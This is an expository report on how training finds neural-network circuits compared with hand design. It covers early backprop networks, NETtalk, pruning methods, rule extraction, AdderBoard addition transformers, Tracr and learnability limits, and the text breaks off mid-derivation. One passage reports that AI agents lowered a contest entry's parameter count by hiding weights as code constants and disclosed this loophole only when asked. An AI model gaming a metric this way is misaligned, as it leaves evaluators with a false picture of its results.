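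Training took 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible inputs, or 91,200 forward and backward passes, with one weight update per sweep. The weights started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3. Each weight change also included 0.9 times the previous change, a technique called momentum. The result is evidence that training can find a working circuit, but not evidence of generalisation, because the network saw every possible input during training.

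The circuit uses remarkably few units, but it needs more precise weights as inputs are added, because each extra pair of inputs doubles the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. With 64 inputs, the largest weight would have to be 2³¹ times the smallest.

### Features that nobody specified

The other task in the 1986 paper was to learn two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and twelve people each. The trees give 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". The network received a person and a relationship and had to turn on the output unit for every correct relative, such as both of Colin's aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate which people shared a nationality or generation.

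The 24 person units fed only six hidden units, which forced the network to encode each person with a few shared features. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the facts, one hidden unit mainly distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the person's branch of the family. Most of the hidden units did not depend on nationality, so an English person and the corresponding Italian had similar codes, and facts about one tree could help with the other. The network got all four remaining facts right.

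Four test cases is very few, and the researchers had made the weights easier to read by shrinking each one by 0.2% after every update, so that only useful weights stayed large. Still, features such as generation were not in the input, and the training procedure did not specify them. This is the earliest clear evidence in this report for both findability and readability, though the network was small enough to print on one page.

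The paper acknowledged that gradient descent could get stuck in poor local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the error. It reported this only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more usually provided a way around the minimum.

### What NETtalk's hidden units had in common

Reading the weights one by one was much less practical for NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, because its standard version had 18,629 adjustable weights. It had 203 input, 80 hidden and 26 output units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave it seven letters at a time and trained it to produce the speech sound for the middle letter. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech, it chose the right sound 95% of the time. It scored 78% on the next 439 words from the same child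 without further training, so it had learned more than a list of words.

The two researchers estimated how much information the weights held by adding random noise to them. Performance hardly changed until the noise altered each weight by about 0.25 on average, which suggested that 4 bits per weight were enough. That comes to about 80,000 bits for the whole network, compared with nearly 2 million for the 20,012-word dictionary they also used. This is an early, rough version of the idea that a large network can have a short description, but the comparison overstates the compression. The 80-unit network they analysed had learned only 1,000 dictionary words, which take about 100,000 bits at the dictionary's average rate. A version with 120 hidden units got 90% of sounds right on the full dictionary after five passes. Its roughly 27,800 weights would take 111,000 bits at the same precision, and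 correcting the remaining 10% of sounds would take many more.

To learn what the hidden units did, Sejnowski and Rosenberg recorded their activity on every letter of every training word. About 20% of the units were highly active at a time. A few had an obvious role (one responded only to vowels), but most took part in several regularities, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg analyzed the units together. For each of 79 letter-to-sound pairs, such as *c* pronounced as /k/, they averaged the activity of each of the 80 units, then used hierarchical clustering to group pairs with similar averages. Vowels and consonants separated completely. Vowel pairs with the same letter clustered together, while consonant pairs clustered more by sound.

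They then repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, and they couldn't match individual units across networks, but the clusters were nearly the same. McCulloch and Pitts had expected many nets to compute the same function, and here training found several of them. A description of the clusters therefore applied to all three networks, unlike a description of particular weights.

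But a cluster doesn't necessarily reveal a mechanism. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* added factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain many measurements. For vowels, it found what looked like a model of tongue height and position, even though that study did not code the sounds by such features. The network's mistakes also fitted this interpretation. However, simple statistics of how English spells its vowels already contained most of the same structure, so the hidden units might have reflected a pattern in the data without computing anything like tongue position.

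The neuroscientists Richard Andersen and David Zipser compared hidden units with real neurons. Area 7a of a monkey's brain combines the position of an image on the retina with the direction of the eyes, which together give the object's position relative to the head. In *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (1988), they trained a network with backpropagation to do the same conversion. Its hidden units responded much like the neurons recorded in area 7a. Zipser later wrote that the hidden units accounted in considerable detail for about half the neurons in the area, which was a surprise because nobody had designed those responses.

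The match doesn't show that brains use backpropagation. In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan trained a network on the same problem by reinforcement learning, which uses only a signal for how well the network did. It behaved similarly to both the earlier networks and the neurons. The task and the form of the inputs probably explain most of the resemblance.

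### Measuring a part by its effect

A unit can be very active and still have almost no influence on the output, so Sanger's contribution analysis (1989) combined activity with weights. *Analyzing Cross-Connected Networks* (Shultz and Elman, 1993) defines a unit's contribution as its activity times its weight to an output unit. In the symmetry detector, a hidden unit with activity 0.99 contributes −8.7 to the output's sum, and one with activity 0.01 contributes only −0.09. Sanger calculated the contributions for every combination of hidden unit, output unit and input pattern in a small version of NETtalk, then looked for the main patterns of variation. Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks in which some connections skip layers.

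Contributions describe the sum that reaches an output, but they don't tell you how badly the network would do without the unit. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted that number. They defined the relevance of unit i as

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i),

where E is the error on the training set. This is ablation, and doing it directly takes a separate pass through the training data for every unit. To avoid that, they imagined a gate αᵢ that multiplies everything the unit sends out. At αᵢ = 1 the unit works normally, and at αᵢ = 0 it has no influence. The slope of the error at αᵢ = 1 then gives an estimate of what would happen if the gate closed completely:

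ρᵢ = E(αᵢ = 0) − E(αᵢ = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, evaluated at αᵢ = 1.

By the chain rule, ∂E/∂αᵢ equals the unit's activity times the derivative of the error with respect to that activity. One backward pass computes this product for every unit.

In the XOR network from the training example above, the estimates are close to the true values. On input (1, 1), h2 had activity 0.5744 and a weight of −0.5 to the output, and the derivative of the error with respect to the output's sum was 0.1390. The estimated relevance of h2 is therefore −(0.1390 × −0.5 × 0.5744) = 0.0399. Removing h2 raises the error from 0.1601 to 0.2014, so its true relevance is 0.0413. For h1, the estimate is −0.0628 and the true value is −0.0573. A negative relevance means the unit was making this answer worse.

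The estimate fails when a unit's effect is far from linear. For example, if all the constants in the hand-designed XOR network are multiplied by 20 and the input is (1, 0), removing h1 drops the output from almost 1 to almost 0, so h1's relevance (measured by the absolute error) is about 1. The gradient gives only 0.0009, because the output sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. Attribution patching, a much later method for large language models, uses the same kind of linear estimate and can fail in the same way.

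Measuring relevance with the squared error that training minimises causes a second problem. Closing a unit's gate is the same as shrinking all its outgoing weights together, so ∂E/∂αᵢ is the sum of each outgoing weight times its own derivative. At a minimum of the error, those derivatives are all zero, so the estimated relevance of every unit is zero too. Mozer and Smolensky saw the practical effect in a network that had learned a rule covering 15 of 16 cases and an exception covering the other. Squared error gave the rule's unit a relevance of 0.029 and the exception's unit 0.033, which ranked the two units in the wrong order. They therefore trained with squared error but measured relevance with the absolute difference between output and target, whose slope doesn't shrink near the target. The relevances became 1.49 for the rule's unit and 0.17 for the exception's.

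Mozer and Smolensky then removed the least relevant unit, retrained, and repeated. One network had to sort pictures of trains into two groups from seven features, of which two were enough. After ordinary training, the network used almost all seven because most correlated with the answer. Trimming left a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, while random removal would have succeeded 9.5% of the time.

Trimming also helped training find a working circuit. On a task in which two input bits select which of four others to copy, four hidden units are enough to represent the function, but networks that started with four failed to learn it in 17% of runs. Networks that started with eight and were trimmed to four never failed.

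Segee (1991) later tested skeletonization on networks that computed the sine of a number. He found that a separate relevance estimate was unnecessary for these networks, because the sizes of the weights could serve as one. This isn't true of every task, since Mozer and Smolensky had examples in which an irrelevant input kept a sizeable weight.

### Second derivatives

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, started from the fact that the first derivatives vanish at a minimum and used the second derivatives instead. They wanted to delete single weights, and they called the resulting increase in error the weight's *saliency*. If you keep only the first nonzero term, the saliency of weight u is

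s = h × u² / 2,

where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight, which measures how sharply the error curves upward as the weight moves. A weight of 0.1 with curvature 50 has a saliency of 0.25, while a weight of 1 with curvature 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1. The larger weight is therefore safer to delete. A procedure much like backpropagation calculates all the curvatures, at about the cost of an ordinary gradient.

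The formula relies on three approximations: training has reached a minimum, the error surface is nearly quadratic, and the effects of deleting different weights add up. Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. The predicted error matched the real error until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. After that the two diverged, partly because the effects no longer added up. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters (60%) with almost no loss in performance.

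Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, argued that the last of the three approximations is usually wrong. In every network they examined, the weights interacted strongly. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, allows the other weights to adjust when one disappears, which changes the saliency to

L = w² / (2[H⁻¹]),

where H is the full table of second derivatives and [H⁻¹] is the diagonal entry of its inverse for the weight w. Suppose two weights both equal 1, each with curvature 1, and the second derivative between them is 0.9. Optimal Brain Damage predicts that deleting either one costs 0.5. But if the other weight rises to 1.9 to compensate, the cost is only 0.095.

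On a trained XOR network with nine weights, Optimal Brain Damage sometimes deleted a weight that the network needed, and retraining could not then bring the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted the correct weight in every run. It also cut networks for three standard logic puzzles, the MONK's problems, from 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4, with the same accuracy.

The interaction between weights matters for reading a network as well as for shrinking it, because whether a part is necessary depends on whether the remaining weights can adjust after it is removed. Pruning also slightly changes the circuit that training found, especially if the network is retrained, so the pruned network's structure is only indirect evidence about the original.

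### Extracting automata and rules

Some researchers tried to translate trained networks back into symbolic form. Lee Giles and colleagues did this for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and feed their hidden activity back as input for the next step. In *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), they used gradient descent to train these networks to accept or reject strings of zeros and ones based on whether they followed a simple grammar.

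Giles and colleagues translated the trained network into a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, an automaton that recognises strings with no three zeros in a row needs four states: the string so far ends in no zeros, one zero or two zeros, or it has already contained three in a row. A recurrent network's state is instead the activities of a few units, each of which can take any value between 0 and 1. To get a finite set of states, they divided each unit's range into q equal intervals, so that N units gave qᴺ boxes. They fed in strings, noted which box each symbol led to, and treated the boxes the network visited as states. A standard algorithm then merged states that behaved identically.

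For well-trained networks, different values of q often gave machines that reduced to the same smallest automaton. Some extracted automata classified long new strings better than the networks they came from, probably because small errors in a network's activities build up over a long string, while the automaton returns to an exact state at every step. In that sense, the automaton describes what the network had approximately learned. Christian Omlin and Giles developed the method further in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996). John Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that the states may come from the observer's choice of boxes, since a finer or coarser division of the same system can produce a different machine.

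In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik extracted rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold" from feedforward networks. Suppose a unit has weights 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 0.6 and 0.4 from yes-or-no inputs A to E, and a threshold of 7. Their method groups similar weights and replaces each with its group's average, here 4.0 for A, B and C and 0.5 for D and E. Any two of A, B and C give 8, above the threshold, but one of them together with both D and E gives only 5. D and E therefore never change the result, and the unit computes "at least two of A, B and C".

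Towell and Shavlik built their networks from an expert's rough rules about DNA sequences, then used training to correct those rules. This gave them an advantage, because the hidden units had names before training began. On their DNA tasks, the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks. Hassibi and Stork suggested applying the same methods to their pruned MONK's networks. No expert had set up these networks in advance, but they were small enough that the original logical rules could be recovered.

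### McCloskey's objection

By 1991, psychologists were using trained networks as models of human abilities. That year, in *Networks and Theories*, the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that a connectionist network is neither a theory nor a simulation of one, although it may help people develop a theory. One of his main examples was Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland's 1989 network for reading words aloud, which reproduced many findings about human readers. Its designers could describe the architecture, the training words and the learning rule, but this description didn't show which regularities of English the network had learned, how it represented them, or which details of the design mattered. McCloskey compared networks to animal models in medicine, which researchers study because they are easier to experiment on than people.

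Seidenberg replied in 1993 by distinguishing *descriptive* theories, which give a systematic account of the phenomena, from *explanatory* theories, which derive them from more general principles. Goldsmith (1998) traces this distinction to Noam Chomsky. Seidenberg held that the general principles of connectionist learning can explain why people read as they do, even if nobody writes down what each unit does. This reasonably explains why a system acquires an ability, but it doesn't answer McCloskey's question about the mechanism in a particular network.

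The extraction work answers that question better, at least for small networks. An automaton or a set of M-of-N rules describes a procedure without referring to weights, and it predicts the network's answers on new inputs, so it can turn out to be wrong. The account of the symmetry detector meets a stricter standard, because it explains why the weights work on all 64 inputs. NETtalk's clusters summarise what groups of units respond to, but you couldn't use them to predict how the network would pronounce an unfamiliar word. Even a complete procedure would describe only the network, so a psychologist would still need separate evidence that people read the same way.

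## How do circuits found by training differ from circuits designed by hand?

Trained and hand-designed circuits are easiest to compare when both exist for the same task. Ten-digit addition has dozens of each because of a public contest called AdderBoard. Its maintainer, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, had asked two AI coding assistants to train the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code's transformer had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644, and other people soon made much smaller ones.

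AdderBoard lists hand-coded and trained addition networks separately. A person works out the weights of a hand-coded network analytically, while a general-purpose learning algorithm finds the weights of a trained one from data, usually by gradient descent, though evolutionary search is allowed. Both kinds of network must write the answer one token at a time, without addition-specific code, and get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62.

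### Two ways to design an adder

The usual design follows the method taught in school, so the network has to line up matching digits, add them, and handle carries.

Attention lines up the matching digits of the two numbers. If each number has ten digits followed by one separator, matching digits are 11 tokens apart. A position code that repeats every 11 tokens is the same for both digits, so a head that attends to positions with that code attends to both. Several of the hand-coded entries use this method.

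A network can detect carries with a single threshold if it writes the lowest digit first. Let s be the sum of the two input digits in the previous place, and z the answer digit written there. Then s − z is 9 or 10 if that place produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it didn't. In 58 + 67, the first place has s = 15 and z = 5, so s − z is 10 and there is a carry. The second place has s = 11 and z = 2, so s − z is 9 and there is another carry, which makes the answer 125.

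A 36-parameter entry by a contestant listed as alexlitz adds without carrying. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains the design. In the first layer, a digit's attention to the marker in front of its number shrinks tenfold with each step away, which gives every digit its place value. The second layer adds up digits times place values, so the network represents the whole sum as one number, such as 85 for 47 + 38. The network writes the largest digit that fits, 8, which then counts as −80 and leaves 5 for the next step.

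The running total needs at least 11 significant digits, and ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about seven, so the design uses double precision. A transformer can represent this circuit, but its designer doubts that one could feasibly learn it. The output scores are so large that training would probably be unstable, and almost nobody trains in double precision.

### What training found

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained adder with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 of the contest's test sums right. The network has one attention head, an MLP with two hidden neurons, and a residual stream of five dimensions, two for the digit and three for its place. The April leaderboard lists Zarechnev's earlier 67-parameter network but not this one.

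The place codes are fixed points 36° apart around a circle, with a slight rise from one place to the next. Digits in the same place share a code. But a transformer predicts each token from the position before it, so the head has to look one place ahead. To do this, it rotates the code it searches for relative to the codes it searches through. Training set the angle to 28.0°. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* describes the same one-place lookahead in the 67-parameter version, where the angle is −29.4°.

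The digits 0 to 9 lie on an arc of another circle, about 7.7° apart. The head averages the two matching digits with roughly equal weight. The midpoint of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, so 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 give averages in the same direction. The direction alone therefore determines the sum. The two hidden neurons then detect whether there is a carry. With one hidden neuron, the network got only 60% of tokens right.

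Zarechnev's account of how carries move from one digit to the next is less clear. He writes that the network can't use its earlier outputs, so it must work out carries from the input digits. But the network outputs the lowest digit first, so its earlier outputs are available, and he later says that the 57-parameter network does pass carries through them. The 67-parameter network may handle carries differently, although both are trained adders with nearly the same architecture.

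### Getting training to work

Long carries are very rare in random sums. A carry that starts in the lowest place and passes through the other nine needs a digit sum of at least 10 followed by nine digit sums of exactly 9. The chance of that is 0.45 × 0.1⁹, or about one in two billion. A network's training set of uniformly random sums would therefore contain almost no examples of them.

To remedy this, Zarechnev started training with 80% carry-heavy examples. According to the project's repository, published under his username evindor, this share falls steadily to zero between training steps 15,000 and 45,000. An earlier version used 30% and removed these examples once accuracy on individual tokens passed 90%. When he tried that rule with a larger share, accuracy dropped as soon as the examples were removed, which brought them back, and the cycle repeated.

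He says the new curriculum raised the success rate from about 10% of random seeds (starting weights) to 100%. A 74-parameter network succeeded in three runs out of three, compared with about one in ten for a 75-parameter network under the old settings. That's probably a real improvement, since a 10% success rate would produce three out of three only once in a thousand tries. But a 50% success rate would do it once in eight, so "100%" is too strong. The two setups also differed in the share of carry examples, the fading rule and one parameter of the network, all at once.

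Better methods also lowered the apparent minimum size. AdderBoard's notes record a "parameter cliff" at around 800 parameters, where several researchers saw accuracy change sharply. Later entrants trained networks less than a tenth of that size.

### How much of the trained circuit did people design?

The 57-parameter circuit came from a combination of training and hand design. Zarechnev started from another contestant's 242-parameter architecture and shrank it in twelve steps, often by finding a pattern in the trained weights and building it into the architecture. For example, one row of the attention weights was nearly all zeros, so he removed it. The digits lay on an ellipse whose two radii differed by only 0.5%, so he made it a circle. In the final network, the same matrix of ten weights is used to prepare digits for the attention head, carry the MLP's result back to the residual stream,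 and help turn the final state into digit scores.

These simplifications weren't always visible in the trained weights. Two of that shared matrix's roles had previously used separate matrices that didn't resemble each other, yet training still worked when he forced them to be the same. Other constraints worked only at some sizes. Restricting the attention output to its simplest form left a 170-parameter network with 0.08% accuracy but worked in the smaller networks. So gradient descent found the trained adder's circuit within a set that a person had already narrowed.

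An adder trained without these restrictions seems to reuse less of its computation. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer trained on addition splits the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and uses different algorithms for different positions. A designer would normally write one rule and reuse it for every digit. MicroAdder also reuses one rule, but largely because its architecture allows few alternatives.

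### The parameter counts are slippery

AdderBoard counts a repeated parameter once and doesn't count fixed position codes at all. That makes sense for a contest, but a "10-parameter" network therefore contains many more than ten numbers. The design that avoids carries has 95 nonzero weights in total, or 36 without identity mappings, which copy values unchanged. *TinyAdder*, which contains code for several versions of this design, includes a 9-parameter version that its designer admits stretches the rules.

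Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a separate contest with stricter rules. The contest counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers as well as trained parameters, so a fixed position code adds to the count if the model stores it.

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports that an AI agent has since lowered the hand-coded record to 5 parameters, with an adder that passed all 10,010 tests. The adder uses a position code with period 11 and a sigmoid gate for carries. In the next session, agents cut the count to one by turning four weights into constants in the program's code. They disclosed the loophole when asked about risks, and Ganesan restored the count to five. But there isn't a sharp line between hiding a weight in the code and using a fixed position code whose values aren't counted as parameters.

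For these reasons, the ratio between the records isn't a good measure of how many extra parameters gradient descent needs. Zarechnev compared his 57-parameter trained network with a 40-parameter hand-coded one and put the gap at 1.43 times. The same trained network has 5.7 times as many parameters as AdderBoard's 10-parameter network and more than 11 times as many as Ganesan's 5-parameter one.

Accuracy is a better comparison. On the April leaderboard, eight of the 19 trained entries score 100% on the test and the other 11 make some mistakes, though entrants may have stopped training once they passed 99%. Of the 21 hand-coded entries, 20 have a verified score of 100%, and the remaining one had passed 8,192 random sums. A perfect test score also means less for a trained network, because the designer of a hand-coded one can often prove that its method works on all 10²⁰ possible pairs of inputs.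 Passing 10,000 random sums without a mistake shows only that the error rate is probably below 0.03%.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Hand-coding weights is slow, so researchers have automated it. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation acts on each position separately, like an MLP layer. A *select* operation compares positions and marks which ones each position reads from, like an attention pattern. An *aggregate* operation averages the values at the marked positions, like the output of an attention head.

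For example, this program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x:

1. At each position, set is_x to 1 if the letter is x and to 0 otherwise.
2. Select the current position and all earlier ones.
3. Average is_x over the selected positions.

On the input "x a c x" it gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), turns such programs into weights. It works out which values each variable can take, then gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. With four possible letters and at most five positions, the program above needs four dimensions for the letter, five for the position, one for is_x and one for the result, plus some for bookkeeping. An MLP layer computes is_x. The attention head's query and key weights give all selected positions the same high score, so the softmax (the step that turns scores into proportions) spreads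 attention evenly over them. The value weights read the is_x dimension, the output weights write the average to the result's dimension, and almost all other weights are zero.

You can read a compiled network like a wiring diagram, since each dimension has a single meaning and each part has a single job. Trained networks seldom have this structure. In ordinary training, no term in the error rewards keeping variables in separate dimensions, and when a network needs more variables than it has dimensions, some of them have to share dimensions.

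Lindner and colleagues tested this by compressing compiled networks. They kept the compiled weights fixed and used gradient descent to learn a projection of the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Variables that had been separate began to share directions, which is called *superposition*. On a program that sorts its input, the compressed network gave nearly the right outputs, but some of its intermediate values no longer matched the program's. So a readable circuit can stop being readable when it is compressed, even though it still does its task.

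### Rewriting a learned circuit by hand

RASP starts from a program and produces weights. Researchers studying InceptionV1, an image classifier, instead started from trained weights and tried to extract the algorithm. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues argued that InceptionV1's neurons often detect understandable features and that the weights between neurons form understandable circuits.

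Curve detectors, one of their main examples, are neurons that each respond to a curve in a particular orientation. Each receives positive weights from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer whose orientations fit along its curve, and negative weights from those that point the wrong way. The weights of one curve detector look roughly like a rotated copy of another's, although training learned each of them separately.

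In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Nick Cammarata and colleagues used this account to write the weights for five layers by hand, from edge filters through lines and simple curves to the full curve detectors. Their artificial neurons responded to curves much as the learned ones did. With the hand-written detectors added, InceptionV1 recovered a substantial part, but not all, of the accuracy it loses without curve detectors.

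A working hand-written circuit is stronger evidence of understanding than a description of what a neuron responds to, because a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced poor detectors. The learned weights also include many smaller connections and irregularities that the hand-written circuit leaves out. Some of these may be noise, but the hand-written circuit's lower accuracy suggests that others help the network.

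InceptionV1 also spreads some features across neurons that mainly detect other things. Furman's example of a car detector comes from this network, and Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. An engineer would be unlikely to design a circuit this way, but it can save neurons because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place in an image, and later layers can usually distinguish them.

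### A case where training matches the design

Training sometimes finds almost exactly the circuit a person would have designed. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) gave transformers linear regression problems. Each input contained N solved examples, each pairing a vector xᵢ with a number yᵢ, plus a new vector x whose number the network had to predict. Every problem used a different linear rule, so this is a small case of the meta-learning described earlier.

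They used *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax. Each example then contributes its value multiplied by the match between its key and the query. If keys and queries read the x part of each token and values read the y part, suitable scaling makes the layer predict

(η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

A linear model makes the same prediction if its weights start at zero and it takes one step of gradient descent on the examples with learning rate η. Suppose the examples are (1, 0) with y = 2 and (0, 1) with y = −1, and the new input is (1, 1). With η = 1, the attention layer predicts ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. The gradient step changes the linear model's weights from (0, 0) to (1, −0.5), so it also predicts 0.5. This is half of the correct value, 1, which the true rule gives with weights (2, −1).

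Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a linear attention layer from random weights on problems with ten inputs and ten examples. Its error was the same as that of the hand-designed layer, and its weights matched after a correction for scale. The correction is needed because doubling one weight matrix and halving another doesn't change the output. Averaging the trained weights with the designed ones also gave the same error. On larger inputs than those used in training, both layers got worse in the same way. These results are much stronger evidence that the layers use the same algorithm than similar accuracy would be, because two different algorithms could both do well on the training problems.

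Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explained this close match in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. They proved that one linear attention layer with Gaussian inputs reaches its lowest possible error by performing a single step of *preconditioned* gradient descent, which can use different step sizes in different directions. If the d inputs are independent and have variance 1, all the step sizes equal n / (n + d + 1), where n is the number of examples. With ten inputs, the step size is 0.48 for ten examples and 0.99 for a thousand. The best network takes a smaller step when it has fewer examples because a small sample is less reliable evidence of the rule.

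That theorem identifies the best weights but doesn't show that training reaches them. But Ahn and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that gradient descent converges to this same optimum. It is unusual to have proofs both that a network can represent a circuit and that training finds it.

Trained networks match the designed construction less closely as they become more realistic. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and behaved like a modified algorithm, GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps. A five-layer network matched GD++ almost perfectly once the researchers had tuned a learning rate and a transformation strength for each layer, but averaging its weights with the designed ones now increased the error. With softmax attention, the trained networks still resembled the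 construction, though less closely. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues could generally prove only that the error has zero slope at weights that implement certain gradient-based algorithms, which doesn't guarantee that those weights are the best solutions or that training finds them.

### Which differences recur

Redundancy is common in trained circuits but not inevitable. It appears when the architecture has room for it, as in Quirke and Barez's separate streams for each digit or the near-copies among InceptionV1's curve detectors. The linear attention layer had almost no room for it, because its best solution is unique up to scale. MicroAdder's redundancy fell as Zarechnev removed parameters, but he had to know which ones to remove, so the final size isn't due to gradient descent alone.

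A more basic reason that trained circuits are often approximate is that sharp decisions are hard to learn. Carrying a digit is a yes-or-no decision, and a smooth network needs very large weights to get close to a sharp step. A designer can write those weights in directly, and one hand-coded AdderBoard entry multiplies a quantity inside its softmax by e⁸⁰. Gradient descent has to build them up in small steps, and the gradient shrinks as the decision becomes sharper. Zarechnev thinks some of his network's extra parameters are there because its carry thresholds are softer. In linear regression, the ideal layer has weights of ordinary size and no sharp decisions, so training can come very close to it.

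Distributed coding depends more on the task, especially on how many features a network needs relative to its number of dimensions. A vision model has to recognise thousands of things, and sharing neurons between cars and dogs saves space and does little harm. An adder needs only a few variables, which is why two of MicroAdder's five dimensions can hold the digit and the other three can hold its place. But Zarechnev built that separation into the architecture, so it isn't evidence that training would have kept the digit and its place apart.

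## Which circuits can gradient descent find, and which can it not?

When training usually misses a circuit, a better mix of examples may be enough for it to find one, as Zarechnev's adders showed. Theorists have therefore looked for tasks that a small circuit can solve but that every training run, or even every efficient learning method, fails to learn.

### Training three threshold gates is NP-complete

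In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with n input bits, two hidden threshold gates and one output gate, the same shape as the XOR network in the first section. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network reproduce every example in a given list.

Their proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle, set splitting, into training examples. The puzzle gives you some items and some sets of those items, and asks you to divide the items into two groups so that neither group contains a whole set. Suppose the items are 1, 2 and 3 and the sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Each item becomes an input bit:

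| Inputs | Wanted output | Reason for including them |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | Always included |
| 100, 010, 001 | 0 | One for each item |
| 110, 011 | 1 | One for each set |

Assume for now that the output gate computes AND. Both hidden gates must then fire on 000, 110 and 011, and at least one must stay off for each single item. Put an item in group A if the first hidden gate stays off for it, and in group B otherwise.

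Group A can't contain the whole set {1, 2}. The first gate fires on 000, so its threshold t is below 0. If it stays off on 100 and 010, then w1 and w2 are each at most t, so w1 + w2 is at most 2t, which is below t. The gate would then also stay off on 110, but it has to fire there. The same argument works for every set and for group B, so any weights that fit the examples also solve the puzzle.

Conversely, the split {1, 3} and {2} gives working weights of (−1, 3, −1) and (3, −1, 3), with both thresholds at −½. Six more examples on three extra inputs force the output gate to act as an AND. An efficient algorithm for training this network would therefore give efficient algorithms for set splitting and every other problem in NP.

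But this worst-case result applies to a network of one fixed size. Blum and Rivest pointed out that a different network, or a different encoding of the input, might make the same examples easy. They proved this for examples that can be fit by a related three-gate network whose output gate computes XOR. A single threshold gate can fit the same examples if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and linear programming can find its weights in polynomial time. Extra units or inputs can therefore make the search easier, as Mozer and Smolensky found when they started with eight hidden units instead of four.

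The proof also concerns threshold gates, which gradient descent can't train. Researchers later extended it to a three-unit network with a piecewise-linear activation function, but for some sigmoid-like functions the problem becomes trivial.

### Decryption as a learning problem

Some functions have small circuits, but no efficient method can learn them, whether its answer is a network of any design or takes some other form. Kearns and Valiant used public-key cryptography to find such functions in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*.

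In a toy version of RSA, a widely used encryption system, you encrypt a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 5 becomes 26. The recipe is public, so an eavesdropper can make as many pairs as she likes. Reversing each pair gives her a labelled example of decryption, such as (8, 2) or (26, 5). The owner of the key knows a secret number, 7, and decrypts by raising the encrypted number to the seventh power and taking the remainder after dividing by 33.

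Decryption therefore has a small circuit, and anyone can easily generate examples of it. But if the eavesdropper could efficiently learn decryption from those examples, they could read the messages. A system based on 33 is easy to break, but nobody has published an efficient way to break RSA with large keys on an ordinary computer.

Kearns and Valiant showed that if RSA and some related problems are hard, no efficient method can learn all the functions in certain simple classes, or even do slightly better than guessing on all of them. These classes include Boolean formulae, finite automata and constant-depth threshold circuits, which resemble small neural networks.

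The result rules out an efficient training method that finds every small circuit. Such a method would have to work for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs, including those that cryptographers designed to hide a pattern, so the result implies little about photographs or sentences in particular. When training works on images and text, the structure of those tasks must be part of the reason.

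### Why the gradient barely depends on the parity

Parity is a different kind of obstacle, because other methods learn it easily. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of n input bits. Each example gives a linear equation about which bits are in the subset, and a few more than n random examples are usually enough to solve for it. Gradient descent fails because the gradient is almost the same for every subset.

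The reason is easier to see if the bits are +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, because the parity of a subset is then the product of its bits.

1. There are 2ⁿ subsets, so there are 2ⁿ parities.
2. Any two different parities are *orthogonal*, meaning that their product averages to zero over all inputs. For example, x1x2 times x2x3 is x1x3, because x2 squared is 1, and x1x3 is +1 as often as −1.
3. Let p be the network's output, h the target parity and g = ∂p/∂w the effect of a weight w on the output. If the error is half the average of (p − h)², its derivative is the average of p × g minus the average of h × g. Only the second part depends on the target.
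4. The 2ⁿ parities act like perpendicular axes in a space with 2ⁿ dimensions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the 2ⁿ possible values of "average of h × g" add up to the average of g². Their mean is therefore the average of g² divided by 2ⁿ.

Write G² for the average of g² added up over all the weights. The squared part of the gradient that identifies the target, averaged over all possible targets, is then at most

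G² / 2ⁿ.

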